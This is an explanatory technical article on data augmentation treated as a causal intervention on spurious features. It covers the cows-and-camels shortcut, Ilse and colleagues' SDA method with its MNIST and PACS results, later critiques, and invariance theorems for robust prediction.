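# Data augmentation as a simulated causal intervention on nuisance features

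## What it means to treat an augmentation as an intervention

Data augmentation is the practice of training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples, such as rotated or recoloured photographs, sentences with a few words replaced, or medical notes rewritten in a different style. Engineers use it because it raises accuracy with little effort. Some researchers explain part of that gain in causal terms. They argue that a good alteration imitates an experiment by changing one factor in the process that produced the data, such as the landscape behind an animal, and leaving the rest as it was. This can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, a prediction rule based on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

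### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, a thought experiment used in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed this failure in real image-recognition software, which classified cows correctly on Alpine pasture but missed them or classified them poorly by the sea.

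Suppose a training set holds 100 pictures of cows, 90 of them on grass, and 100 pictures of camels, 10 of them on grass. The rest of the animals are on sand. A rule that looks only at the background, with grass meaning "cow" and sand meaning "camel", is right for 90 cows and 90 camels, or 90% of the time. In a region where the proportions are reversed, the same rule is right 10% of the time. Here the animal's shape is the causal feature, the part of the input whose relation to the label (the correct answer) stays the same from place to place. The background is the spurious feature, because its relation to the label changes.

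A network that could learn to use either the animal or the background may well rely on the background, which often gives the stronger signal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cow and camel problem into a small synthetic test in which the background features are 100 times as large as the animal features.

### The causal vocabulary

Grass does not cause an animal to be a cow, so the correlation must have another source. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) suggest in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* that the source is the country where the photographer worked. A photographer in Switzerland is more likely to see a cow on a green pasture than a camel or a desert. The country is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even though neither causes the other.

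The figures above could come from pooling equal numbers of photographs from two imaginary countries. In one, 95% of the animals are cows and 95% of the landscapes are grassy. In the other, both shares are 5%. Within each country, animal and landscape are independent, but in the pooled photographs about 90% of the cows stand on grass (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

A structural causal model writes such a story down as a list of equations, one for each variable, which compute the variable from its direct causes and some random noise. In the model that Ilse and colleagues use, the country c influences both the landscape d and the animal y. The landscape determines background features h_d, such as colour and texture. The animal determines features h_y, such as its shape. Together h_d and h_y determine the image x. The causal graph is the same model drawn as arrows:

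h_d ← d ← c → y → h_y, with further arrows from h_d and from h_y to x.

The path d ← c → y is a backdoor path, which connects two variables through a common cause rather than through an effect of one on the other. Someone who knew the country of every photograph could remove the link between landscape and animal by comparing pictures within each country. If nobody recorded the country, a model may exploit the correlation. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* that this is consistent with the model's training objective, since the correlation helps on data from the same source.

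An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to illustrate how this differs from observation. The barometer reading normally indicates the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. Similarly, the probability of a cow is 0.9 given that a picture shows grass, but given do(grass) it is 0.5, the share of cows in the whole collection.

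Ilse and colleagues note that physically intervening on the landscape would mean moving a cow to a desert. They propose editing existing images instead. An edit can replace the intervention when the edited image matches the one the camera would have produced after a real change to h_d, a requirement they call intervention-augmentation equivariance.

A counterfactual is more specific than an intervention. It is the version of one particular example that would have existed if one factor had been different and everything that does not depend on that factor had stayed the same. Intervening to set the background to sand produces pictures of all sorts of cows on sand, whereas the counterfactual of a given photograph shows the same cow in the same pose on sand. To compute it, we infer the noise terms from the photograph, replace the equation for the background, and run the model again with those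 noise terms.

Nobody has the full set of equations for real images. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that observational data and a causal graph do not determine the distribution of image counterfactuals. For example, we cannot tell from photographs whether the same cow would have been dustier in the desert, so an edited image is at best an approximation to the counterfactual. Ilse and colleagues do not need each picture to be exact, because they generate many random variants of every image and rely on the whole collection to resemble data from the intervention.

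Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call a prediction causal when it runs from causes to their effect and anticausal when it runs from an effect back to its cause. Their example of anticausal prediction is reading handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image from which the model must recover the 7. Recognising a cow is also anticausal if the label records which animal stood before the camera. It is causal if the label records what a person who looked at the picture called the animal, because the image then causes the label. Researchers disagree about which description fits most tasks. Ilse and colleagues hold that most problems of generalising to new settings are anticausal, whereas the general scheme in the survey by Kaddour and colleagues includes the content of the image among the causes of the label. "Causal feature"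 is therefore a slightly misleading name for a feature with a stable relation to the label, since the causation can run in either direction.

### Three conditions, and what breaks without them

Now redraw the background of every picture by the toss of a coin. About 50 cows and 50 camels end up on grass, the background rule is right 50% of the time, and the animal's shape is as good a guide as before. A model that wants a low training error has to look at the animal. For this to work, three things must hold:

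1. The edit reaches the spurious features.
2. The edit leaves the causal features alone.
3. The label attached afterwards is correct.

Suppose the editing software fails on half the pictures and returns them unchanged. Then 70 of the 100 cows are on grass, 45 in the unchanged pictures and 25 in the redrawn ones, as are 30 camels. The background rule is now right 70% of the time, so it is a weaker shortcut but still useful when the animal is small or half hidden. The figure is also 70% if the software works perfectly but the training set keeps every original and adds one redrawn copy of each.

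An edit that misses one feature in every picture is worse than an edit that misses some of the pictures. If the software randomises the colour of the ground but never its texture, texture still predicts the animal 90% of the time. Ilse and colleagues concede that in real applications we usually can't check that an augmentation covers everything in h_d.

Damage to the causal features has a different effect. If the new landscape covers the animal in 40% of the pictures, a model that reads shapes perfectly is right on the other 60% and guesses on the rest, for 80% accuracy overall. The shortcut has not come back, but the model has less to learn from. Damage that differs between the species is more dangerous. If the software regularly clips the camel's hump but leaves cows intact, a ragged outline becomes a new sign of a camel. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern about text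 in their survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. A person asked to rewrite sentences without negation words may introduce some other telltale pattern.

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or follow the background. If 20% of the redrawn pictures get the wrong label at random, shape agrees with 80% of the labels and background with 50%, so shape is still the better predictor. But if the labels come from a model that learned the background shortcut from the original pictures, it will label a cow on sand as a camel, and the background will predict every label in the new data.

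### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

So far every edit has changed the background and kept the label. These label-preserving edits show what the picture would have looked like with a different landscape. A label-flipping edit instead changes the causal features just enough to make another label correct. For example, an editor can replace the cow with a camel, leave the grass as it is, and change the label to "camel".

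The second procedure should also defeat the background rule, though this is less obvious because it never changes a background. Suppose each of the 200 original pictures gets a twin with the animal swapped and the background unchanged. The 90 cows on grass produce 90 camels on grass, the 10 camels on grass produce 10 cows on grass, and the pictures on sand follow the same pattern. The 400 pictures now include 100 of every combination, and the background rule is right 50% of the time. Because the two pictures in each pair share a background but have opposite labels, a rule that uses only the background must get exactly one of them wrong. Feder and colleagues make this argument for any model that relies on spurious features alone.

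However, the original images must stay in the training set. A model trained only on the copies with swapped backgrounds would see 90 camels and 10 cows on grass, so the background would predict the label as strongly as before, but in the opposite direction. Redrawing backgrounds at random doesn't require keeping the originals.

Redrawing an image's background requires knowing which features are irrelevant to the label, while editing the image to change its label requires knowing which features determine that label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) derives the ideal label-changing edit in a simple linear model. The edit changes only the causal features of each example, moving them towards the average of the opposite class. Training on the resulting data recovers the classifier that ignores the spurious features.

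Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried both label-preserving and label-changing edits on photographs. They used ImageNet-9, a set of images in nine broad classes, which includes test versions with backgrounds taken from pictures of other classes. The label-preserving edit kept the object and, in the most successful variant, shuffled the pixels of the background. The label-changing edit removed the object and filled the hole to match its surroundings, and the model was trained to classify the result as "not" the original class. This only partly flips the label, since no new object replaces the old one. They cut out a rectangle because a hole in the shape of the object would have revealed what it was. Training the model to assign equal probability to all nine classes instead worked poorly at removing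 the shortcut.

| Training data | Original test images | Background from a random other class | Background from the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added edits | 82.0% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| Background pixels shuffled, label kept | 83.5% | 57.1% | 53.3% |
| Object removed, hole filled by a generative model | 80.5% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Both of these edits | 81.2% | 58.2% | 54.2% |
| Object removed, hole filled with tiles of background | 81.9% | 46.5% | 45.9% |

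Both routes helped when the background was misleading, and combining them helped most. The gains were two to seven points against a gap of thirty or more, so the shortcut was weaker but mostly still there. In the last row, filling the hole with repeated tiles of background made the model worse on swapped backgrounds than no augmentation did. The model had probably learned to take tiling, a spurious feature introduced by the edit, as a sign that the object was absent, and the swapped test images also contain tiled backgrounds.

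### More data, less overfitting

Older descriptions of augmentation don't mention causes. Ilse and colleagues quote two of them, that it artificially expands the training set and that it reduces overfitting, and find both vague. In the cow example, expanding the training set would not by itself remove the correlation, because a thousand times as many photographs from the same two countries would still show 90% of the cows on grass. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) makes the same point about artificial images, noting that a generator sampled without any intervention reproduces the joint distribution of the training data, including the confounding.

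The shortcut also differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its particular sample and does badly on fresh data from the same source. The background rule scores 90% on such data, so a held-out test set drawn from the same pool will never expose it. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to the habit of shuffling all the data together before splitting off a test set.

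A gain in accuracy is weak evidence that an augmentation worked as an intervention. Shuffling the backgrounds raised accuracy even on the original test images, where backgrounds are helpful, and Chang and colleagues attributed this to the model having seen more images of the objects. They measured reliance on the background by swapping in a background from another class and recording how much the predicted probability of that class rose. The rise was 10.1 percentage points without augmentation, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with objects removed. Shuffling therefore gave the best accuracy of any single edit but reduced reliance on the background less than removing objects did, perhaps because a shuffled background keeps its colors.

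In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue that augmentation changes how easily a network learns each feature. This explanation needs neither causes nor extra data. For example, blurring a black-and-white photograph removes much of the fine texture of grass but little of the outline of a cow, so the outline comes to dominate training. In one experiment, they randomly moved a spurious feature by up to two pixels in each pass through the data and changed no other pixel. Performance on test images improved significantly.

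This fits poorly with a purely causal reading, because a mark that has moved by two pixels still predicts the label. The shift only made the mark harder to learn. Its effect may not last as long as that of redrawing the feature at random, which leaves no association with the label to learn, however long the training lasts. The mathematical results of Shen and colleagues assume a fixed training time, so they don't show whether a network trained for longer would learn the shortcut.

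## Random rotations and colour changes as interventions on image style

Ilse and colleagues worked out when an image transformation, such as a rotation or a change of colour, has the same effect as an intervention. They also proposed a way to choose suitable transformations from a list and tested the approach on one synthetic dataset and three image datasets. They studied domain generalisation, in which a model trained on several domains (sources or settings, such as different hospitals) has to work in a domain that was not in its training data.

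In the slides for their talk, Ilse and colleagues apply the causal graph of the cows and camels to a medical example. The domain d is the hospital, the label y is the disease, and the confounder c is the geographical location. The hospital affects the colours of the image, h_d, and the disease affects the shapes in it, h_y. The image x therefore depends on the location along two routes:

c → d → h_d → x and c → y → h_y → x

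Intervening on the hospital would mean sending a patient's tissue to a different laboratory. Changing only the image's colours would work just as well, because the hospital affects the image only through h_d.

### When a transformation counts as an intervention

Write f for the process that turns the features into an image, and aug for a random transformation of the finished image. Intervention-augmentation equivariance, the requirement that an edit match a real change to h_d, then means that every such transformation has a matching intervention on h_d for which

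aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

The left side represents taking a picture and then editing it, while the right side represents changing the feature in the world before taking the picture. Since h_y is the same on both sides, the edit must not change anything that the label caused.

Rotation is the simplest case. Rotating a photograph of an upright sheet of paper by 30 degrees gives the same picture, apart from the corners, as tilting the sheet by 30 degrees before photographing it. Rotations form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Hue shifts also form a group, because hue is an angle on the colour circle, as do the six ways of reordering the red, green and blue channels.

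Suppose that a group element g can act on images and on h_d, that it leaves h_y as it is, and that f respects the action. Then the condition follows in a few steps:

aug(x) = g·f(h_d, h_y) = f(g·h_d, g·h_y) = f(g·h_d, h_y) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

Replacing g·h_y with h_y is the step that can fail in practice. It is an assumption about the data and can't be derived algebraically. Ilse and colleagues make this assumption for handwritten digits, arguing that rotation doesn't change a digit's shape. But Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Not Just Pretty Pictures* that a rotation of more than 90 degrees can turn a 6 into a 9.

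The transformation is random because nobody has measured h_d. We would need to know how far each digit is tilted to set it upright, but not to rotate it randomly. If a digit starts at an unknown angle θ and we add an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, the new angle is also uniformly distributed, whatever θ was. It therefore carries no information about θ or the domain. This is a noise intervention, which sets h_d to a random value instead of a fixed one. Ilse and colleagues add that methods which first estimate h_d for each image and then standardise it seem to do worse than random changes.

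The argument depends on the range of the random changes. If rotations were limited to 10 degrees either way, digits from a 0-degree domain would end up between -10 and 10 degrees and digits from a 30-degree domain between 20 and 40, so the domain could still be identified from the angle. Random hue shifts scramble red and green completely, but they don't change black, white or grey, which have no hue.

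### Choosing transformations with a domain classifier

The selection algorithm, Select Data Augmentation (SDA), starts from a list of common transformations: rotation, translation (moving the image sideways or up and down), scaling, shearing, vertical and horizontal flips, and changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It has three steps.

1. Split the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
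2. For each transformation in turn, train a classifier to predict which domain an image came from, applying the transformation to its training images. Record the classifier's accuracy on the validation set.
3. Average over five runs with different random seeds. Keep the transformation with the lowest domain accuracy, along with any others that lie within its standard error.

The model that predicts the label then trains on images altered by the chosen transformations. The idea is that if a classifier can no longer predict an image's domain after a transformation, the transformation must have weakened the arrow from d to h_d. The algorithm requires a domain label for each training image, but no images from the test domain.

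Domain-adversarial networks, an older method, also use a domain classifier, but they train the label model's internal features to make that classifier fail. SDA uses its domain classifier only to help choose the transformations, not to train the label model.

### The synthetic regression

Ilse and colleagues first tested a case where they knew which features were spurious. They drew a confounder with five components, computed d and y from it with random linear maps, and computed h_d from d and h_y from y in the same way, adding a little noise each time. They then trained a linear regression to predict the sum of the components of y from the five components of h_d and the five of h_y. In the test data, they drew d independently of the confounder, so h_d no longer predicted y.

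The augmentation added random noise between −10 and 10 to some of the ten features. This noise was about as large as the features' natural spread, so it made them poor predictors without erasing them. When the noise covered all five spurious features (h_d) and none of the causal ones (h_y), the test error fell to that of a regression trained on h_y alone, which was the lowest of all. Adding noise to h_y raised the error, but even with some causal features noisy, the regression beat one trained without augmentation as long as the noise covered at least three of the five spurious features.

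An imprecise augmentation can thus still help if it removes more of the shortcut than of the signal. The threshold of three out of five is specific to this setup and can't be used to judge how precise an edit has to be elsewhere.

### Rotated and coloured digits

Rotated MNIST rotates images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Each angle is a domain. The number of training examples of each digit varies at random between 80 and 160, so the mix of digits differs somewhat between angles. The model trains on three angles and is tested on the fourth.

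SDA chose rotation every time, and the label model then trained on images rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Accuracy averaged 95.9%, compared with 85.7% without augmentation, 87.4% for a domain-adversarial network, and 88.3% for a version of that network designed for cases where the domain is correlated with the label.

These figures are weaker evidence for the causal account than they look, because the angle hardly predicts the digit, so there is little shortcut for augmentation to remove. With class sizes between 80 and 160, someone who knew only the angle and always guessed the most common digit would be right about 13% of the time, against 10% by chance.

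Augmentation probably helped mostly by showing the model the missing angles, a simpler explanation that also fits the pattern of the gains. It raised accuracy by 20.7 points when the unseen angle was 0 degrees and by 16.3 points when it was 90, but by only 2.5 points at 30 and 1.2 at 60, which lie between angles the model had seen.

Colored MNIST, which Ilse and colleagues took from Arjovsky and colleagues, contains a much stronger shortcut. Digits 0 to 4 get label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get label 1, and then a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Red goes with label 0 and green with label 1, except that the colours are swapped for 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

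A model that uses only colour is therefore right about 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both because of the flipped labels, which is about the best a model can do without using colour.

Without augmentation, the network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. With the hue shifts and translations that SDA selected, it scored 72.1% in training and 74.1% in the test, which was within one percentage point of the ceiling. The network had almost entirely stopped relying on the shortcut.

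This dataset doesn't match the causal graph exactly, since the colour depends on the label and not on a common cause. The method still works because randomising the colour makes it independent of its causes, whatever they are.

Two methods that try to find stable features by comparing domains did worse, even though their settings were tuned on the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, reached 66.9%, and the related method REx reached 68.7%. But neither method started from a hand-written list that happened to include hue.

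### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

PACS is a harder and more realistic test. It contains 9,991 images of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people in four domains, each a different style: photograph, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Ilse and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then trained it on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. SDA selected changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

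| Unseen style | No augmentation | Selected colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Cartoon | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| Photograph | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Sketch | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| Average | 67.1% | 74.9% |

The average was higher than that of the eight other methods compared, the best of which reached 73.4%. More than half of the gain came from sketches, which are black lines on white. Ilse and colleagues explain that a model relying on colour will do badly on them, and that random colour changes in training make it use other features. This explanation agrees with the causal account, but the average depends heavily on this one style. Over the other three styles, colour changes averaged 75.8%, and two other methods did slightly better, with 77.1% and 76.1%.

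### Why rotation hurts on PACS

Ilse and colleagues applied every transformation on their list at once to check whether more augmentation is always better. If it were, there would be no need to select among them.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Selected transformations | All transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

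On Rotated MNIST and PACS, using all the augmentations was worse than using none. On Colored MNIST, the full set still helped a great deal, presumably because it includes hue changes, and removing the colour shortcut helped far more than damaging the shapes hurt.

Ilse and colleagues found that some transformations were very harmful even when used alone, and they give random rotation on PACS as an example. Rotating an image of a horse doesn't change its label, but it removes a cue that holds across styles. Animals and people are usually upright in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a model can learn that legs are at the bottom and a head is near the top, and this remains true in a style it hasn't seen. With random rotation, the model has to learn to recognise a horse at any angle, even though nearly every horse in the test images is upright.

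In the graph, orientation belongs to h_d in Rotated MNIST and to h_y in PACS. Rotating an image therefore intervenes on a nuisance factor in Rotated MNIST but damages a causal feature in PACS, and a correct label is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Wang and Veitch (2022) define label-preserving transformations causally in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. A transformation t preserves the label only if, for each input X(z) with nuisance value z, t(X(z)) equals X(z′), the input that would have existed with some other nuisance value z′. Rotating a digit by 30 degrees meets this definition if z is the digit's angle, but rotating a horse does not if being upright is part of what horses look like in every domain. They give changing colour in bird classification as another failure, since a recoloured bird may be a different species.

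### What a failing domain classifier can tell us

SDA selects transformations only by how badly the domain classifier performs. A transformation that turned every image black would reduce the classifier to guessing, so SDA would select it, even though it would also make the label impossible to predict. None of the three steps prevents this, so the person who draws up the list of transformations has to know to leave it out. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that this reliance on prior knowledge is a practical limitation.

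A subtler form of the same problem follows from the paper's own graph. Because the domain is correlated with the label, information about the domain reaches the image along both routes. Suppose every background is redrawn perfectly at random in the earlier collection of 100 cows and 100 camels, where 90 of the cows and 10 of the camels were on grass. A classifier trained to predict the original landscape can still predict "grass" for every cow and "sand" for every camel, and it will be right 90% of the time. An edit that also blurred the animals would push its accuracy towards 50%, so the algorithm would rank the blurring above the perfect intervention. This error grows with the correlation between domain and label, and the method is meant for cases where that correlation is strong.

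The domain classifier may have little information to use, as in Colored MNIST. Both training domains contain about equal numbers of red and green digits, and differ only in how often the colour agrees with the shape, 65% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Even the best possible classifier could identify the domain from the image only 52.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Hue was therefore selected on a difference of a couple of points at most. Translation may have been selected by luck, or because moving a digit makes its shape harder for a simple network to detect, and a network that can't detect the shape can't determine whether the colour matches it.

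On PACS, the selected colour changes raised label accuracy by almost eight points, although they probably left the style fairly easy to recognise, since a pencil line or a brushstroke is still visible after a change of hue. If a transformation can help this much without hiding the domain, domain accuracy is a poor way to explain why it works.

This is possible because a model can carry information without using it. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) gives a simple proof. Any model that computes features h(x) and then a prediction c(h(x)) can be given extra features q(x), such as the domain, that the final step ignores. Every prediction stays the same, but anyone who inspects the features can now read off the domain. A network trained on recoloured PACS images could similarly encode the brushstrokes that reveal a painting without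 using them to classify horses.

Testing the transformations one at a time can also miss useful combinations. If colour and texture each reveal the domain, the domain classifier still does well when only one is removed. Neither transformation then looks useful, although applying both might work.

Ilse and colleagues concede that an augmentation may alter h_y as well as miss part of h_d, and that they usually can't check. They defend the method with the synthetic experiment, in which imperfect augmentation still helped. They also showed on Rotated MNIST that the algorithm reliably picks the best setting when the list contains several versions of the same transformation. Rotated MNIST is the most favourable case, because a single known feature separates its domains and the labels carry almost no information about the domain.

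An obvious fix is to also measure how much an augmentation damages the image. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2023) compares augmentations on PACS by their diversity, meaning how hard the altered images are for the model to fit, and their consistency, which reflects how little they distort the data. A black image would have low consistency, however well it hid the domain. High accuracy required a balance between diversity and consistency.

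### Features that depend on the domain but are worth keeping

The most serious later criticism is of the goal itself. The graph of Ilse and colleagues treats everything that the domain causes in the image as spurious, but Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that this is often false. They use photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, each of which is a domain. The exact number of trees in the background is a useless detail, but the background also shows whether the camera stands in a savanna or a rainforest. This helps to identify the animal even at a camera the model has never seen, since wild elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemala. It helps most when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

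They therefore divide the features that vary with the domain into robust ones, such as habitat, and spurious ones. They recommend randomising only the spurious ones, and call this a targeted augmentation.

In a linear model with unlimited data from each domain, they calculate what it costs to randomise both kinds. Let the robust attributes vary between domains with variance τ², let β be their effect on the label, and let γ² be the ratio of τ² to the noise with which the attributes show up in the image. The average squared error on new domains then exceeds the best achievable by

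τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²).

This equals the share of the label's variation that the robust features could have explained. It doesn't shrink as the number of training domains grows, because the model can't learn the connection between those features and the label. A model without augmentation may do almost as badly with few training domains, but it improves as domains are added. With a targeted augmentation, once the number of domains D is large enough, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

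Gao and colleagues checked this by cutting out animals and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The backgrounds came either from any camera or only from cameras that had also recorded the species, which roughly preserves the habitat. They did the same with birdsong, pasting calls into recordings from any region or only from the same region. The scores below are for new cameras and microphones. They range from 0 to 100 and weight rare and common species equally.

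| | No augmentation | Any background | Matching background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Bird recordings | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Randomising everything was better than doing nothing in both cases, so the approach of Ilse and colleagues would have been worth using here. It was 1.8 points worse than the targeted version in one case and 4.1 points worse in the other. A domain classifier could not have identified the targeted version as better, because matching backgrounds leave more clues about the camera's location. SDA would therefore tend to select arbitrary backgrounds.

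The two approaches also have different aims. Gao and colleagues want good average accuracy over domains like those in training, and they place Ilse and colleagues in a line of work that seeks good accuracy in the worst case. Discarding the habitat makes sense for a model that is expected to recognise an elephant in a Guatemalan zoo.

Colour changes worked well on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which the model has to detect tumours. Gao and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the two stains that laboratories use, and accuracy at new hospitals reached 90.5%, against 75.3% for the best alternative they tried. They still warn against removing every trace of the hospital, because the training hospitals treated patients at different stages of cancer, and the stage is related to what a tumour looks like.

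The gains were much smaller with CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. Stain changes raised its accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1%, so the shortcut had done little harm.

### Replacing the list of transformations

Rotations and colour changes cannot turn a cartoon into a photograph. Yuan and colleagues adopt the causal framework of Ilse and colleagues but replace the fixed list of augmentations with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they use to edit each training image following a written instruction such as "a sketch of an elephant". They trained classifiers on a single domain plus the edited images and tested them on the remaining domains of four benchmarks, including PACS. On average, the edits beat the strongest conventional augmentation by about 5 percentage points, while that augmentation beat plain training by only 1.1 points.

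The comparison favours the generator in one respect, because its instructions name the styles on which the classifier will be tested. Yuan and colleagues also tried retrieving suitable pictures from the generator's training data, without editing them, and in several cases this worked about as well. A retrieved sketch of another elephant is not a counterfactual version of the elephant in the training image, so at least part of the benefit must come from seeing examples of the new style, as it probably did with the rotated digits.

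*Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* (2025) keeps the conventional transformations and adds a causal correction during training. The method groups the training images by style and adjusts for the groups, much as one might compare cows and camels separately within each country. The paper combines the method with nine existing augmentation methods and reports a gain of 1.84 points in image classification when training on a single domain.

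## Proofs that invariance to a nuisance factor gives robust predictions

Random colour changes helped a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons to recognise sketches, but we can't predict from that result how the model would do on the next unseen style. Several research groups have proved theorems that allow such predictions, at least under stated assumptions. The basic idea is that if a model's predictions don't change when a nuisance factor changes, its accuracy should hold up in any setting that differs from the training data only in that factor. The theorems differ mainly in what someone has to know beforehand.

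### Groups of pictures that show the same object

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use datasets in which the same person or object appears more than once. They call the causal features core features and the spurious ones style features. Two photographs of the same person wearing glasses may differ in lighting, posture or image quality, but they have the same correct label. The differences between examples of the same person or object reveal the style features, so nobody has to list them.

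Their method adds a penalty to the usual training objective. Let f_θ(x) be the prediction for image x by a model with weights θ, let Y be the label, and let ID be the identity of the person or object. Training then minimises

average loss + λ · average of Var(f_θ(X) | Y, ID).

The variance measures how much the predictions differ among pictures with the same label and identity, and λ sets how strongly training discourages such differences. A picture adds nothing to the penalty if no other picture has the same label and identity.

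The main theorem covers logistic regression with two classes. It assumes that the label influences the image (anticausal prediction) and that the style features enter the image linearly:

X = k(X_core) + W · X_style.

X_style has q components, and the matrix W has full rank, so no combination of style changes cancels out in the image. The style features must also vary randomly in the training data, and the groups must contain at least q differences between pictures of the same object. Let L_∞(θ) be the worst expected loss when the style features can shift by any amount. With probability 1, ordinary training leads to L_∞ = ∞. As the sample grows, L_∞ under an infinitely strong penalty approaches the lowest value that any θ can achieve.

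Logistic regression scores an image by the weighted sum x·θ. If θ gives any weight to a style direction, a large enough shift in that direction pushes the score arbitrarily far to the wrong side. Ordinary training almost surely gives style some weight, because in a finite random sample style is never exactly useless for fitting the labels. An infinite penalty forces x·θ = x′·θ for any two pictures x and x′ in the same group. Their difference consists entirely of style, so θ must give that difference no weight. If the groups supply q independent differences, these cover every style direction, and θ gives no weight to style at all.

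A second theorem shows that if ξ limits the size of the shift, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the loss within groups. The user can therefore set λ = √ξ according to how large a shift they want to guard against. The approximation holds only when both the shift and the natural variation within groups are small.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried the penalty on neural networks, which the first theorem doesn't cover. They trained a network to detect glasses in photographs of celebrities, after lowering the image quality of the pictures with glasses. Without the penalty, the error was 2% on similar pictures and 65% when the pictures without glasses had the lower quality. With a penalty on photographs of the same person, the errors were 13% and 28%, so the network lost some accuracy on familiar data but relied much less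 on image quality.

### Counterfactual invariance

Two photographs of the same person are only a rough substitute for a counterfactual pair, since many things differ between them at once. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the ideal exactly. Let Z be the nuisance factor and X(z) the input that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

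f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. Feder and colleagues give the example of a model that reads clinical notes and predicts a diagnosis. Z is the hospital, and X(z) is the note that would have existed at hospital z for the same diagnosis. If someone has to guess X(z) by rewriting the note, invariance to a bad guess guarantees nothing.

In ordinary data, each note comes from one hospital only, so nobody can check the definition directly. However, counterfactual invariance implies a statistical independence that we can check, provided someone recorded Z. Veitch and colleagues prove that the form of this independence depends on the direction of causation:

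- In anticausal prediction, f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label Y.
- In causal prediction, where a confounder links Y and Z, f(X) is independent of Z overall.

Let X* be the part of the input that the nuisance factor Z doesn't affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only X*, so we need to know when X* is independent of Z.

The cows and camels illustrate the anticausal case. If 90 of 100 cows and 10 of 100 camels are on grass, a model that classifies every animal correctly predicts "cow" for 90% of the pictures on grass and 10% of those on sand. Its predictions vary with the background overall, but among cows alone it predicts "cow" on both backgrounds. A penalty for predicting "cow" at different rates on grass and sand would therefore count against the perfect model. The selection algorithm of Ilse and colleagues has this problem because its domain classifier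 doesn't treat each label separately.

Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful is a causal problem, because readers decide after reading the text. Suppose half of the reviews are positive and about books, and the other half are negative and about clothes. In each half, 50% of the reviews are detailed. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A model that uses only the level of detail gives the same mix of predictions for positive and negative reviews. But among the helpful reviews, only 50% of the positive ones are detailed, compared with 100% of the negative ones, so the model's predictions are independent of sentiment overall but not within that label.

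If the correlation comes from data selection rather than a confounder, causal prediction can also require independence within each label. Veitch and colleagues prove this for purely spurious associations, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once we know X* and Z.

When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, independence from Z overall is called demographic parity, and independence from Z within each label is called equalised odds. These two definitions of fairness usually conflict, and the theorem shows that the causal structure determines which one follows from counterfactual invariance.

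Passing such a check doesn't prove that a model is counterfactually invariant. For example, moving two patients to another hospital could raise the predicted risk of one and lower that of the other by the same amount, leaving the overall distribution of predictions unchanged. Veitch and colleagues note that training on actual counterfactual pairs avoids this problem, but such pairs are hard to obtain for text.

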